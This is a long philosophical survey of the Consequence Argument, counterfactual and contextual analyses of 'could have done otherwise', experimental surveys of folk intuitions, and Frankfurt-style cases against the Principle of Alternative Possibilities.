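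Compatibilists can also reply that van Inwagen would not be in Jerusalem in thirty seconds no matter what he chose to do now, whereas Tim would stop at two martinis if he chose to. Van Inwagen himself advises compatibilists to accept that Tim is able to perform a miracle and to show that this is harmless. They can point out that the miracles would be tiny and look perfectly natural, and that they never actually occur, because if Tim is determined to have a third martini, he is also determined not to use his ability to refuse it. Van Inwagen compares this to a pane of glass that is determined never to break. If someone threw a brick at it, it would break, and it would then not have been determined never to break, but nobody finds this paradoxical. Van Inwagen does not think he has refuted Lewis, only that he has shown what someone must accept to hold Lewis's position.

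### Giving up the fixity of the past

A compatibilist can instead keep the laws and reject NP. John Saunders proposed this in 1968, and John Perry has defended a similar view. On this approach, if Ruth had gone out, our laws would have held without exception and P would have been false. This does not mean that she could have changed the past. Cyr and Gilley (2025) explain in *No Easy Compatibilism* that the world in which she goes out had a different past all along, rather than sharing our past until noon and acquiring a different one when she opens the door.

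Lewis worried about how different that past would have to be. Small differences tend to grow, so he found it hard to imagine that two worlds governed by our laws could remain almost alike for thousands of years and then diverge at noon. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, argues that such worlds almost certainly exist. In our best deterministic theories, a world that starts in a state close enough to ours will stay as close to ours as we like for any finite time. The rapid growth of small differences then helps the compatibilist, because worlds that are almost identical until shortly before noon can differ greatly soon afterwards. For every number on a roulette wheel, there is a world that obeys our laws and stays very close to ours until someone spins the wheel, and in which the ball lands on that number. Dorr thinks that the same holds for neurons, which can fire in any medically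 possible pattern within a few seconds. If so, the past would have differed only microscopically had Ruth gone out. A comet strike on Washington yesterday would have required larger differences, since the comet would have had to be on a different course for weeks or perhaps years, but human choices seldom require so much.

Dorr also has an argument that puts pressure on the incompatibilist, and it does not mention freedom at all. Suppose that determinism is true and that you did not blink a moment ago. The following claims all seem true:

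1. If you had blinked, the remote past would have been exactly the same.
2. If you had blinked, the laws of nature would still have held.
3. Whatever follows from things that would have been true if you had blinked would also have been true.

But the past and the laws entail that you did not blink, so the three claims imply that if you had blinked, you would not have blinked, which is absurd. Dorr keeps the second and third claims and rejects the first, while Lewis rejects the second. Either way, a fixity principle about what would have happened is false, even though it seemed as obvious as its counterpart in the Consequence Argument. Dorr concludes that incompatibilists can no longer defend their premises just by saying how plausible they are.

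An incompatibilist can reply that the cases differ. She can agree that the past or the laws would have been different if Ruth had gone out, and conclude that Ruth was not able to go out. This reply is consistent, but she is using the fixity principle as a limit on what people can do, and she still has to justify that limit.

*Ginet's Principle* is an attempt to explain why the limit is appealing. Ginet's own formulation was that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past". Van Inwagen calls the actual past, in all its detail, "Clio". If the fixity of the past is false, Ruth can do something such that, if she did it, she might be able to say truly, "Clio is not the actual past." Van Inwagen thinks no one could have such an ability, though he does not accuse those who disagree of denying the obvious. He holds this view even though the changes would be microscopic, because his principle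 concerns the exact past.

Part of the Consequence Argument's appeal may come from the idea that nobody can affect the past, which compatibilists can accept. Dorr denies that his view involves any backwards causation. Lewis already has to allow that if Ruth had gone out at noon, some of her neurons would have fired differently a little earlier, and nobody concludes that her leaving would have caused that. To avoid this, we would have to say that the past would have been exactly the same until the moment of the action. But then if Dorr, who was in his kitchen until one o'clock one day, had begun driving to Princeton at noon, he would have jumped instantly from the kitchen to the car. If a different action can go with a few seconds of different past without causing the difference, the same may be true over a longer period.

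Cyr and Gilley defend the argument against Christian List's charge that it confuses physical facts with facts about agents. They also think that both ways of denying a premise have serious drawbacks. We ordinarily think that the past and the laws of nature limit what we can do now, so a compatibilist who gives up one of these principles has to explain why it seemed true. Lewis can say that the principle about the laws seemed true because we can't break them, and Saunders and Dorr can say that the principle about the past seemed true because we can't affect it.

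### What a conditional analysis would show

Suppose the conditional analysis, or some improved version of it, were correct. Then Ruth was able to go out, because she would have gone out if she had chosen to, and so she had a choice about whether to stay at home. NQ would then be false even if determinism were true. Since line 1 follows from determinism and the argument is valid on Huemer's reading, at least one of its premises would have to be false. Which one depends on our account of counterfactuals. On Lewis's account, a law would have been false if she had gone out, so NL is false. On Dorr's, the past would have been different, so NP is false. Sekatskaya and Schurz develop a version of their own account for each option. They see a natural connection between the conditional analysis and Saunders's reply, because the different past would have led to a different action through a different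 decision, and the if-clause supposes such a decision.

Incompatibilists reason in the opposite direction. They say that if the analysis implies that people can act in ways that would have required a different past or different laws, the analysis is wrong, because any philosopher's definition of "can" is less certain than the claim that nobody can do this. Neither side makes a logical mistake. If determinism is true and people would sometimes have acted differently if they had chosen to, then the analysis and the two premises cannot all be true, and each side rejects what it finds less plausible.

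Ruth's phobia gives the incompatibilist an independent reason to reject the simple analysis. But a compatibilist needs only a sufficient condition for the ability to do otherwise. Schlosser designed his account partly to provide one in answer to Huemer's version of the Consequence Argument, which he considers the strongest.

Lewis's reply may also need such an account. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends him against the charge that acting freely in a deterministic world requires the ability to perform miracles. But she argues that his view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that we have this ability anyway. To solve this problem, she proposes a broadly conditional account of ability. On this account, Ruth is able to go out because she would have succeeded if she had chosen to, but she is unable to throw a stone faster than light because she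 would have failed if she had chosen to. Beebee acknowledges that incompatibilists tend to reject accounts of this kind.

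## Which facts are held fixed in "could have done otherwise"

Defenders of the Consequence Argument ask what Ruth could have done given the entire past and all the laws of nature. A friend who says that Ruth could have gone out, since the door was open, seems to hold far fewer facts fixed. Some compatibilists conclude that both are right, because what a person "can" do depends on which facts we hold fixed. They add that free will does not require the ability to do otherwise with all the facts held fixed.

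### "Can" as compatibility with certain facts

Lewis stated the idea in a 1976 article on time travel. He thought that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context of the conversation settles which facts. For example, it was true to say that Lewis, unlike an ape, could speak Finnish, because his speaking it was compatible with the facts about his larynx and nervous system. But it was also true to tell someone looking for an interpreter that he couldn't speak Finnish, because his speaking it was not compatible with a larger set of facts that included his never having learned the language.

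The linguist Angelika Kratzer published a similar account in 1977, which List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, adopts. On her account, "can" always comes with a qualifier of the form "in view of X", though speakers usually leave it out. In view of the available transport, we can get from London to Paris by plane, train or night bus. In view of what we can afford, perhaps we can only take the bus. The general rule is:

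A can do B in view of X if and only if: "A does B" is logically consistent with X.

The more facts X includes, the fewer things A can do. Ruth can go out in view of the condition of her legs and the open door. If determinism is true, she cannot go out in view of P and L, which together entail that she stays in. In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles (2025) uses the term "all-in" possibility for what is possible given the complete past and all the laws.

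Kratzer imagined a judge who wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A Professor Schielrecht tells him that the question makes no sense, because given the whole situation of the crime, including the murderer's dispositions, the man could not have done anything else. Kratzer replied that the professor had misunderstood the judge, who was asking what the murderer could have done in view of only some aspects of the situation. Lewis similarly complained that fatalists take facts we rightly ignore when we say what someone can do, and disguise them as facts of a kind we count as relevant.

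An incompatibilist can accept this account of "can" and still insist that free will requires all-in possibility. Knowles considers three reasons for this view. One is that Ruth cannot change the past or the laws. Knowles gives the usual compatibilist reply that she could go out without changing either, and adds that she would have to change them only if we had already decided to hold them fixed. Another is that a possibility seems more real the more of the actual world we hold fixed. But if we held all of it fixed, including the future, only what actually happens would be possible, whether or not determinism is true.

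Knowles thinks the remaining reason is a good one. Free will concerns what a person can do in her own situation, not just what the laws of nature allow. Those laws also allow her to run a hundred metres in 9.5 seconds. So it is reasonable to start with her whole situation, and a compatibilist who wants to leave part of it out has to explain why. Ignorance would not be a good enough explanation. If we left out the exact state of Ruth's neurons just because we could not discover it, her freedom would depend on our ignorance.

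### Kenny's cards

Anthony Kenny, himself a compatibilist, argued in the 1970s that ability is not a kind of possibility at all, because it does not obey the same logic. He had two principles in mind:

1. If something is the case, then it is possible.
2. If it is possible that p or q, then it is possible that p or it is possible that q.

Against the first, Kenny pointed out that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in his life without having the ability to hit it. Against the second, he gave the example of a pack of cards lying face down. I can draw a card that is either red or black, since every card is one or the other, but I can't draw a red card at will, nor a black one. Kratzer's rule cannot allow for this, whatever facts we put into X, because if "I draw a red or a black card" is consistent with X, then either "I draw a red card" or "I draw a black card" must be consistent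 with X too.

The darts example is weaker than the card example. The player lacks the general ability to hit the bull, but it is less clear that he lacked the specific ability on the occasion when he hit it. The card example shows that having an ability requires some control over the result. The third card from the left may be red, and nothing stops me from taking it, but I don't know that it is red.

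A compatibilist can meet this objection by adding a condition. List mentions David Storrs-Fox's suggestion that someone is able to do something only if it is possible for her to do it and she would succeed if she tried. If I tried to draw a red card, I might easily draw a black one, so I don't have the ability to draw a red card. Combining the conditions also avoids the main objection to the conditional analysis. Ruth would go out if she tried, but if her phobia makes it impossible for her to try, she fails the condition that going out is possible for her.

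Kenny's objection therefore leaves open the question of which facts to hold fixed. Compatibility with certain facts may be necessary for an ability even if it is not sufficient, and an incompatibilist needs to claim only that compatibility with P and L is necessary.

### List's two levels

List rejects the conditional and dispositional analyses and agrees with incompatibilists that a free agent must have more than one course of action open to her. But he denies that physical determinism rules this out. His argument depends on the difference between two ways of describing the world. A description in terms of fundamental physics covers every particle. A psychological description covers Ruth's beliefs, desires and plans, together with ordinary features of her surroundings, such as the door. List calls the state that this second description picks out an "agential state". He makes two assumptions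 about how the levels are related:

- Supervenience: there can be no difference in the agential state without some difference in the physical state.
- Multiple realisability: different physical states can give rise to the same agential state.

Suppose that Ruth is still making up her mind at five to twelve, and that two slightly different arrangements of the particles in her brain, s₁ and s₂, would each amount to exactly this state of mind.

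| | World 1 (actual) | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state at 11.55 | s₁ | s₂ |
| Agential state at 11.55 | Ruth is undecided | Ruth is undecided |
| What the physical state leads to at noon | She stays in | She goes out |

Both worlds have our laws, and physics is deterministic in both, since s₁ can lead only to her staying in and s₂ only to her going out. But either action could follow her agential state at 11.55. If the two worlds have also been alike at the agential level all along, a single history at that level branches at noon.

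List states this more generally. Let h and h′ be any two physically possible histories of the world, and let hₜ be the part of h up to time t. Let σ(h) be the agential history to which h gives rise. Physical determinism says:

if hₜ = h′ₜ, then h = h′.

It does not follow that:

if σ(h)ₜ = σ(h′)ₜ, then σ(h) = σ(h′).

An action is "agentially possible" for someone at t if she performs it in some history that matches the actual one at the agential level up to t. In this sense it was possible for Ruth to go out.

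The model shows only that what is possible for an agent can differ from what is physically possible. List also has to argue that agential possibility is the kind that matters for free will. He starts from the principle that our best scientific theories of a subject are our best guide to what exists in it. We believe in electrons because physics needs them. The best theories of human behaviour, such as decision theory, describe people as choosing from a set of options, and adding or removing an option can change what the theory predicts even if nobody would have chosen that option. List concludes that we should take these options to be as real as electrons. When we say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we mean that he could have done so given his capacities as an agent, not given the full physical history of the world.

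List accepts that his view could turn out to be wrong. If psychology itself were deterministic, so that people's agential states left only one action open to them, they would not have free will. He thinks this is unlikely, because factors such as genes, upbringing and education have so far explained only part of the variation in how people behave.

### Whether the alternatives are real

Cyr and Gilley compare List's model to a video game. The player seems able to reach either of two later states. Each state of the game can arise from several strings of code, but the string actually running leads inevitably to one of the two. They argue that a player who discovered this would rightly conclude that she had no real alternative. She could not have predicted the outcome from the screen, but that was only a limit on what she knew.

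List replies to this kind of charge in *Mechanical Choices* (2022). He argues that a system is deterministic or indeterministic only relative to a level of description, and that treating the physical level as the only one that counts would be arbitrary. Ecosystems and institutions are no less real than protons, so higher-level indeterminism need not be less real either.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that agential possibility is only ignorance, but it does not answer Cyr and Gilley's other objection, that List has quietly given up one of the fixity principles. Since our laws hold in both worlds in the table and the physical states at 11.55 differ, the physical past must have differed too. If we hold the complete past and the laws fixed, only World 1 remains.

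List also argues, in *What's wrong with the consequence argument* (2019), that the Consequence Argument rests on a category mistake, because it mixes statements about physics with statements about what agents have a choice about. Cyr and Gilley reply that such mixtures make sense. For example, someone who pressed a button may have had a choice about whether there was an electron in the collider at CERN, while the rest of us had none. An incompatibilist could also apply the argument to a purely physical description of what happens in Ruth's house at noon. If nobody has a choice about those physical events, and they settle the agential-level fact that Ruth stays in, then nobody has a choice about her staying in.

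Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, reach a similar conclusion using the example of a woman deciding between tea and coffee. Three physical states could each amount to her deliberation. One leads to her drinking tea, another to coffee, and the third to vodka, which she was not even considering. The physical past has put her in the first state. The other two futures could come about only through physical states that List's own definition of physical possibility excludes, so she has only one option.

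They think List should admit that he is an ordinary compatibilist who rejects the fixity of the past. They suggest that he replace that principle with a weaker one, "Supervenient Fixity", on which no one can do anything such that, if she did it, the laws or the agential past would have been different. The physical details of the past may vary as long as everything at the agential level stays the same. His position would then resemble Dorr's, but it would add a rule about which differences in the past to allow. A compatibilist who says that a knee injury limits what a runner can do, while the exact state of her neurons does not, needs a rule of this kind.

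The repaired view still has a problem with luck. If everything about Ruth's mind up to noon is compatible with either action, then nothing in her mind explains why she stayed in rather than went out. List replies that one action can be the rational one even though others are possible. When Martin Luther stood by his criticism of the Church, he could have renounced it, but only standing by it fitted his convictions. Alfred Mele objected that whether an agent does the rational thing or something else then depends on microscopic facts that she cannot control. Sekatskaya and Gebharter require that a free action be one that the agent's deliberation makes sense of. This rules out her picking up the vodka because a neurological disorder moves her hand against her will, but it does not explain why she takes tea and not coffee. They accept that nothing about her settles this in advance, and regard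 this as a drawback that comes with having alternatives with the same agential past. The drawback seems serious for a compatibilist, since it is one that libertarians usually face, and Hobart was drawn to determinism partly because it avoids it.

### Wright's atoms

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, raises a different objection. Even if the social sciences need to attribute options to people, they do so to explain behaviour, not to justify blame. An anthropologist may need to describe a religion in detail to explain an ancient ritual, but her success does not justify the ritual. Similarly, a theory could explain all our practices of praising and blaming without showing that anyone deserves blame. List's argument from the social sciences would be unaffected even if responsibility required determinism to be false. Wright reports that List replied in correspondence that responsibility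 belongs to the agential level, so we should assess claims about it there. Wright agrees that it belongs there, but says this leaves open whether responsibility has a further condition that determinism would rule out.

He also argues that physical facts limit what agents can do. Suppose you live in London and wonder on Friday night whether to visit a friend in Manchester the next day. You have the money and the time, but in the end you stay at home to work. If determinism is true:

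1. The atoms of your body could not have been anywhere but London on Saturday.
2. If those atoms could not have been elsewhere, your body could not have been elsewhere.
3. If your body could not have been elsewhere, you could not have gone to Manchester.
4. Therefore, you could not have gone to Manchester.

List would object to the second step, because it moves from what is physically possible to what is possible for a person. Wright supports that step with an imaginary machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it misses. The machine is deterministic, but the atoms' paths vary slightly in ways nobody can see. On List's account, either light could have come on after any given firing, because the visible facts up to that point are compatible with both. Wright thinks that if a detector showed that the atom was heading for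 the slit, we would no longer say of that firing that the green light could come on. He sees no difference in principle between the machine and a person.

He is probably right about what we would say, but a follower of Kratzer can explain it differently. Once the detector has given its reading, we start to speak about what is possible in view of the atom's path. Similarly, once we know that Lewis has never studied Finnish, we say that he can't speak it, but it is still true that he could speak it in view of his anatomy. The machine also differs from a person in that it does not choose between the lights. What you do on Saturday depends on what you decide, and Knowles thinks we should leave that part of the situation open.

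### Leaving out the agent's will

Knowles agrees with List's general strategy but thinks List holds the wrong facts fixed. Microscopic facts sometimes do limit what a person can do. A thief may be able to bend one shiny piece of metal with his teeth but not another because only the first has the atomic structure of gold. Knowles also thinks List holds too many psychological facts fixed. To predict which ice cream Freddy will buy from a van, we first list his options, which are roughly the flavours the van sells. Then we use his tastes, his boldness and his parents' instructions to work out which he will choose. If we had already used his tastes to determine his options, we would have nothing left to use in comparing those options. Knowles therefore thinks that a person's preferences help to settle which option she chooses, not which options she has.

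He therefore proposes that we hold fixed everything about the agent's situation, down to the smallest particle, except her will. Her will includes her character, values and aims as well as her desires and intentions at the time. Her physique and her other mental capacities, such as how quickly she solves mathematical problems, count as external and stay fixed. He calls this kind of possibility "gap-agential" because the description of the situation has a gap where her will should be. Ruth could have gone out if the door was open, since nothing outside her will ruled out her leaving, but not if it was locked.

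This is a version of Schlick's idea that freedom is the opposite of compulsion, and Knowles supports it with an argument about excuses. When someone pleads that she had no alternative, she means roughly this:

"I did it only because my external circumstances left me no alternative. Anyone in my place, however virtuous, would have done the same, so what I did shows nothing bad about me."

This is a good excuse. But suppose she can say only that her external circumstances and her character together left her no alternative. Then "anyone in my place would have done the same" means that anyone exactly like her would have done the same, which sounds more like a confession. Knowles concludes that only a lack of alternatives in the gap-agential sense excuses people. The argument requires only that people have an excuse when they did something solely because they had no alternative, not that responsible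 people always have alternatives.

An incompatibilist can reply that Knowles has described only one of the ways in which a lack of alternatives excuses. She may agree that a thief whose action was causally determined shows his greed by stealing, but still deny that he deserves blame for it. Knowles thinks it contradictory to call someone wicked for what he did without blaming him. But we can recognise that a dog is vicious without thinking that it deserves blame, so the argument needs a further premise about how people differ from dogs.

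Knowles stresses that his view is not the conditional analysis. Suppose a hypnotist has made someone not want to go for a walk. It may still be true that she would have gone if she had wanted to, so the conditional analysis implies that she could have gone. On Knowles's account, she could not have gone. The hypnotist's influence is external to her will, so we hold it fixed, and it rules out her wanting to go.

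This view seems hard to combine with determinism. The state of the world long before Ruth's birth is external to her, and together with the laws it entails everything about her will. Holding that state fixed would therefore fix her will too, which Knowles wants to leave open. He answers that the reason for not holding her will fixed is also a reason for not holding fixed any earlier facts that, with the laws, entail it. He thinks we should hold all the external facts fixed only at times when we can contrast them with her will, above all at the time of the action. This is consistent, but it means that Knowles too rejects the fixity of the past or of the laws as a limit on what Ruth could have done. His case for doing so depends on the arguments about choice and excuses.

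Internal compulsion is a harder problem. Ruth's phobia seems to be a fact about her own mind, and if we leave it out of the facts we hold fixed, along with the rest of her will, we have to say that she could have gone out. Knowles replies that the phobia is not really internal. Like Schlick, he treats a compulsion as an outside affliction that interferes with the person's normal decision-making. He accepts that such a condition does not reduce someone's freedom when it is part of who she really is. A kleptomaniac who defends his thefts by saying "That's just the way I am" should not be excused on that ground.

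An incompatibilist may object that if determinism is true, all our desires come from outside us. Knowles replies that events before a person's birth could not have interfered with her true nature, because she did not yet have one. He has no account, though, of which desires belong to a person's true self. He says that everyone needs one, since everyone agrees that desires implanted by hypnosis or brainwashing are not the person's own. But his view depends on one more than most ability accounts do, because without it we cannot say whether Ruth, with her phobia, could have gone out. Self-governance accounts are meant to identify which desires are a person's own.

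Kenny's objection about control applies here too. Knowles imagines a random chemical reaction in outer space that could go either of two ways. For each outcome, nothing outside my will rules out my acting in such a way that it occurs. But I have no choice about the reaction. Knowles concludes that gap-agential possibility may be necessary for a free choice between alternatives but is not sufficient.

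### Whittle's contextualism

List and Knowles each argue that one set of facts is the right one to hold fixed when we ask about free will. In her 2021 book *Freedom and Responsibility in Context*, Whittle denies that there is a single right set. She holds that the standards for calling someone free or morally responsible vary with the context in which we speak, just as a man can be tall in a conversation about jockeys but not in one about basketball players. On her view, the judge may truly say that the murderer could have acted otherwise, and a philosopher discussing the Consequence Argument may truly say that the murderer could not have, because they are holding different facts fixed.

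This would explain why each side finds its own claims so obvious. It also fits Wright's machine, where new information changes what we are willing to say. And it offers an answer to Whittle's own question about Stella, whose neurological property guarantees that she will decide to steal. Whether that property takes away her ability to refrain would depend on whether the context requires us to hold the property fixed.

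The judge and the philosopher seem to disagree about whether the murderer deserves to be in prison. If contextualism is correct and both are right, it is hard to see whose answer should decide whether the murderer stays there. A contextualist can say that courts set their own standards and that nothing said in a seminar makes the verdict false. But an incompatibilist will ask whether those standards are fair, and the fact that courts use them doesn't show that they are. List and Knowles at least try to answer this question, by giving reasons for not holding certain facts fixed.

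### What ordinary speakers hold fixed

Both sides often claim to have common sense on their side, and since the early 2000s philosophers have tested these claims with questionnaires. Eddy Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner reported some of the first results in *Surveying Freedom* (2005) and *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006). They questioned small groups of undergraduates at Florida State University who had not studied the free will debate. In their main scenario, a supercomputer deduces everything that will happen from the laws of nature and the current state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it predicts that he will rob a particular bank at a particular time, and he does. In other versions he saves a child or goes jogging. The percentages who answered "yes" were as follows:

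| What Jeremy does | He acted of his own free will | He deserves blame or praise | He could have chosen not to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 76 | 83 | 67 |
| Saves a child | 68 | 88 | 38 |
| Goes jogging | 79 | not asked | 43 |

In another scenario, someone repeatedly re-creates the universe from the same starting conditions and with the same laws. Each time, a woman called Jill steals a necklace at the same moment. Of those who read the scenario, 66 per cent said she acted of her own free will and 77 per cent said it would be fair to blame her.

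The researchers concluded that incompatibilism is not the natural view many philosophers think it is. The last column of the table gives less support to ability accounts. In two of the three versions, most people said that Jeremy could not have chosen otherwise, although most said he had free will. If they understood the story, they were holding enough facts fixed to exclude the alternatives and did not think this mattered to whether he had free will. Responses to the bank robbery suggest that what people hold fixed also varies with the moral character of the action, which makes it hard to derive a single meaning of "could" from ordinary usage.

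Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got very different answers in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007). They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including people's decisions. In Universe B, they completely cause everything except human decisions. Over 90 per cent thought Universe B was more like ours. Nichols and Knobe then asked some participants whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72 per cent said Bill was fully morally responsible.

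Nichols and Knobe suspected that the horror of Bill's crime had distorted people's judgement, so in a further experiment they compared a rapist with a man who cheats on his taxes. In the deterministic Universe A, 64 per cent of participants held the rapist fully responsible, but only 23 per cent held the tax cheat fully responsible. In an indeterministic universe, the figures were 95 per cent for the rapist and 89 per cent for the tax cheat. This supports their suspicion, but a later meta-analysis by Adam Feltz and Florian Cova found that emotion has only a small effect on such judgements. Something else may therefore explain why people respond differently to a general question and a story about a particular person. Participants in these experiments also judged responsibility, not what anyone could have done, so the results are only indirect evidence about which facts people hold fixed.

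Many participants may have misunderstood determinism. Nahmias and Dylan Murray found that people who denied free will in deterministic scenarios also tended to agree that what the characters wanted or decided had no effect on what they did. This confuses determinism with something like fatalism. Nahmias and Murray argued that such answers are not evidence for incompatibilism, because anyone whose decisions made no difference would obviously lack free will.

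People also make the opposite mistake. In 2020, Nadelhoffer, David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Nichols re-examined two of the studies that had seemed to support compatibilism. They found that participants often read indeterminism into the story, and still thought that the characters' decisions might have turned out differently with everything beforehand the same. This largely explained why they had called the characters free. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Elise Dykhuis later found that misunderstandings of both kinds are very common. The percentages from the early studies are therefore poor evidence for either side, because they don't show what people would say about Ruth if they really supposed that P and L entailed her staying in.

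Andrew Latham has suggested that the conflicting answers may reflect a feature of the concept itself. His recent book *Indirect Freedom* argues that our ordinary concept of free will is conditional. Bauer (2026), in *Hot Off The Press*, describes the book as drawing on both experimental philosophy and neuroscience. According to the summary in Interacting Minds' *Indirect Compatibilism and Free Will*, free will requires indeterminism or special libertarian powers if these actually exist, but not otherwise. This view is unrelated to the conditional analysis of "could", because its condition concerns what our world is like rather than what an agent would have done.

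On this view, people who believe that our own choices are undetermined should deny that the inhabitants of a deterministic universe elsewhere are free. But if they learned that our world had always been deterministic, they should conclude that free will never required undetermined choices. A 2008 experiment by Adina Roskies and Nichols fits this prediction. Participants were more willing to accept that people could be morally responsible in a deterministic universe when it was described as our own than when it was described as a different one. Alternatively, people may be reluctant to stop blaming those around them, whatever they learn about the laws of nature. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need participants who understand determinism and believe that it is true of their own lives.

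## Frankfurt's argument that responsibility does not need alternatives

Defenders of ability accounts try to show that Ruth could have gone out even if determinism is true, because they think she would not otherwise be free or responsible. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, rejected that assumption. His target was a principle that almost everyone on both sides of the debate then accepted, now usually known as the Principle of Alternative Possibilities:

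A person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), defenders of the principle usually accept that the alternative may have been available only before the act. A man too drunk to stop himself from punching someone may be responsible because he could have stayed sober. A counterexample must therefore involve someone whose responsibility does not derive from an earlier choice like this.

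### Jones and Black

Frankfurt began with coercion, because the principle seems to explain why we excuse people who act under threat. Suppose that Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible. But he might act entirely on his earlier decision, even though the threat would have been enough to make him give in. Frankfurt thought that Jones would then be as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. On this view, a threat excuses Jones only if he acts because of it.

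An opponent can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his involvement. He is an excellent judge of what people are about to decide. If he saw that Jones was going to decide against the action, he would make sure that Jones decided to perform it and then did so. But Jones decides to perform it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

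Frankfurt left open how Black would intervene. He invited anyone with a theory of "could have done otherwise" to choose a method that would remove that ability under their theory. Black might use hypnosis, a potion or direct control of Jones's neurons, and a machine or some natural force could take his place. Frankfurt concluded that Jones could not have done otherwise but was just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

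The reasoning behind this verdict does not depend on the details of the story:

1. Circumstances can make an action unavoidable without playing any part in bringing it about.
2. If they play no part, the person would have acted in the same way, and for the same reasons, without them.
3. Circumstances that make no difference to what she does or why she does it do not affect her responsibility for it.
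4. Therefore, a person can be responsible for an action that she could not have avoided.

Frankfurt also explained why the principle seems true. When people say they could not help what they did, we assume that whatever made the action unavoidable also led them to do it. Someone who knew that this factor had nothing to do with her reasons for acting would be disingenuous if she offered it as an excuse.

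We can adapt the case to Ruth. Suppose she has promised to visit a friend at noon but stays at home because she would rather finish a novel. The door is open and she has no phobia. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a device in her brain. If she were about to decide to go out, the device would detect this and make her decide to stay, but it never has to intervene. If her door had been locked instead, she could still have decided to go and tried the handle, and a defender of the principle could blame her for not doing so. The device seems to remove even that alternative. Yet it contributes no more to her staying than a lock she never tried, and her friend seems to have just as much reason to complain.

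### Acting only because one could not do otherwise

Frankfurt considered revising the principle to say that a person is not responsible if she acted because she could not have done otherwise. He saw that incompatibilists could use this version as easily as the original. If determinism is true, Ruth stays in because of earlier causes, and according to incompatibilists those same causes make it impossible for her to do anything else. They could then say that she stays because she cannot do otherwise. Frankfurt preferred a principle that excuses fewer people:

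A person is not morally responsible for what she has done if she did it only because she could not have done otherwise.

Because of the word "only", the new principle allows determined agents to be responsible. The causes that made Ruth's staying unavoidable may also have helped to produce it, but she stayed because she really wanted to. She did not stay only because she could not do otherwise, so the principle does not excuse her. The 1969 article does not explain what it is to really want something, which was the subject of Frankfurt's later work.

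### Twitches and other small alternatives

Frankfurt suggested that Black might predict the decision from a twitch in Jones's face that always appeared before he decided one way and never before he decided the other. Some critics reply that Jones then has an alternative after all, since his face could have behaved differently. Naylor gave a more promising version of this reply in 1984, arguing that Jones could have avoided performing the action on his own, because if Black had intervened, Jones would have performed it as a result of the interference.

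John Martin Fischer calls these alternatives "flickers of freedom" and argues that they are not robust enough to make anyone responsible. An involuntary twitch is not something Jones does. If Black had intervened, he would have controlled Jones, and it is hard to see how the possibility of being controlled could explain why Jones is responsible when he acts for his own reasons.

Some defenders of the principle answer that the alternative does not have to be an action, because it matters as evidence that Jones was not determined to act as he did. This answer may suit libertarians, but it does not help defenders of ability accounts, who think that determined agents can be responsible. Others say that Jones would at least have refrained from making the choice himself, and that refraining is a way of doing something. In Ruth's case, if the device had acted, her friend should have blamed the neuroscientist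 and not her. But Ruth could not have brought this about by any decision, since the device would have acted before she made one.

### The dilemma about the sign

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet used the sign that Black relies on to construct a more damaging objection:

1. The sign that Jones will decide as Black wishes either guarantees that decision or does not.
2. If it does, an earlier cause has determined the decision, and a libertarian will deny that Jones is responsible for it.
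3. If it does not, Jones could still have decided otherwise after the sign appeared, while Black stood by.
4. Either way, the story gives a libertarian no reason to accept that someone can be responsible without having an alternative.

This dilemma helps libertarians answer Frankfurt, but it does not help defenders of ability accounts. *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases* (Cohen 2016) points out that compatibilists who accept the principle cannot object that the story treats a determined agent as responsible, since they think determined agents can be responsible, so they need a different answer to Frankfurt.

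In reply to the libertarians, Fischer grants that the sign determines Jones's decision and leaves open whether Jones is responsible. He argues that, since Black still contributes nothing to what happens, if Jones is not responsible it must be because of how his decision came about, not because Black left him no alternative. But a libertarian can say that the cause of the decision had already removed Jones's alternatives, whether or not Black was there.

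Others have tried to design a case in which the decision is not determined. In Derk Pereboom's example, Joe is considering whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He would decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and perhaps not even then. A device in his brain would detect such a thought and make him decide to evade the tax. The thought could occur at any moment before he decides, but it never does, and Joe evades the tax. Nothing determined his decision, but he could not have decided otherwise, because the thought he needed to do so would have triggered the device. Joe could still have had the thought, so the case again raises the question about small alternatives.

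Mele and Robb (1998), in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases*, gave an example that needs no sign. Bob is deliberating about whether to steal a car, and nothing determines the outcome of his deliberation. Before he decides, Black secretly starts a deterministic process in Bob's brain. At a certain moment, this process will cause Bob to decide to steal the car unless he makes that decision on his own at that very moment. It also blocks the pathways in his brain that any other decision would need. Bob makes the decision on his own. As Ginet and Palmer (2010) explain in *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case*, Bob's own undetermined process produces the decision, although earlier circumstances ensured that he could not have done otherwise. Black never has to predict anything, so the example does without the sign on which the dilemma depends.

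Widerker and Carlos Moya doubt that the case is coherent. If Black's process is still active at the moment of decision, it is hard to see why it does not also cause the decision. Mele and Robb stipulate that Bob's brain gives priority to the undetermined process whenever the two coincide, but the critics question whether a brain could work like that. Moya also objects that the blocked pathways make Bob insensitive to reasons, because Bob would have decided to steal the car even if he had learned that its alarm system would almost certainly kill him.

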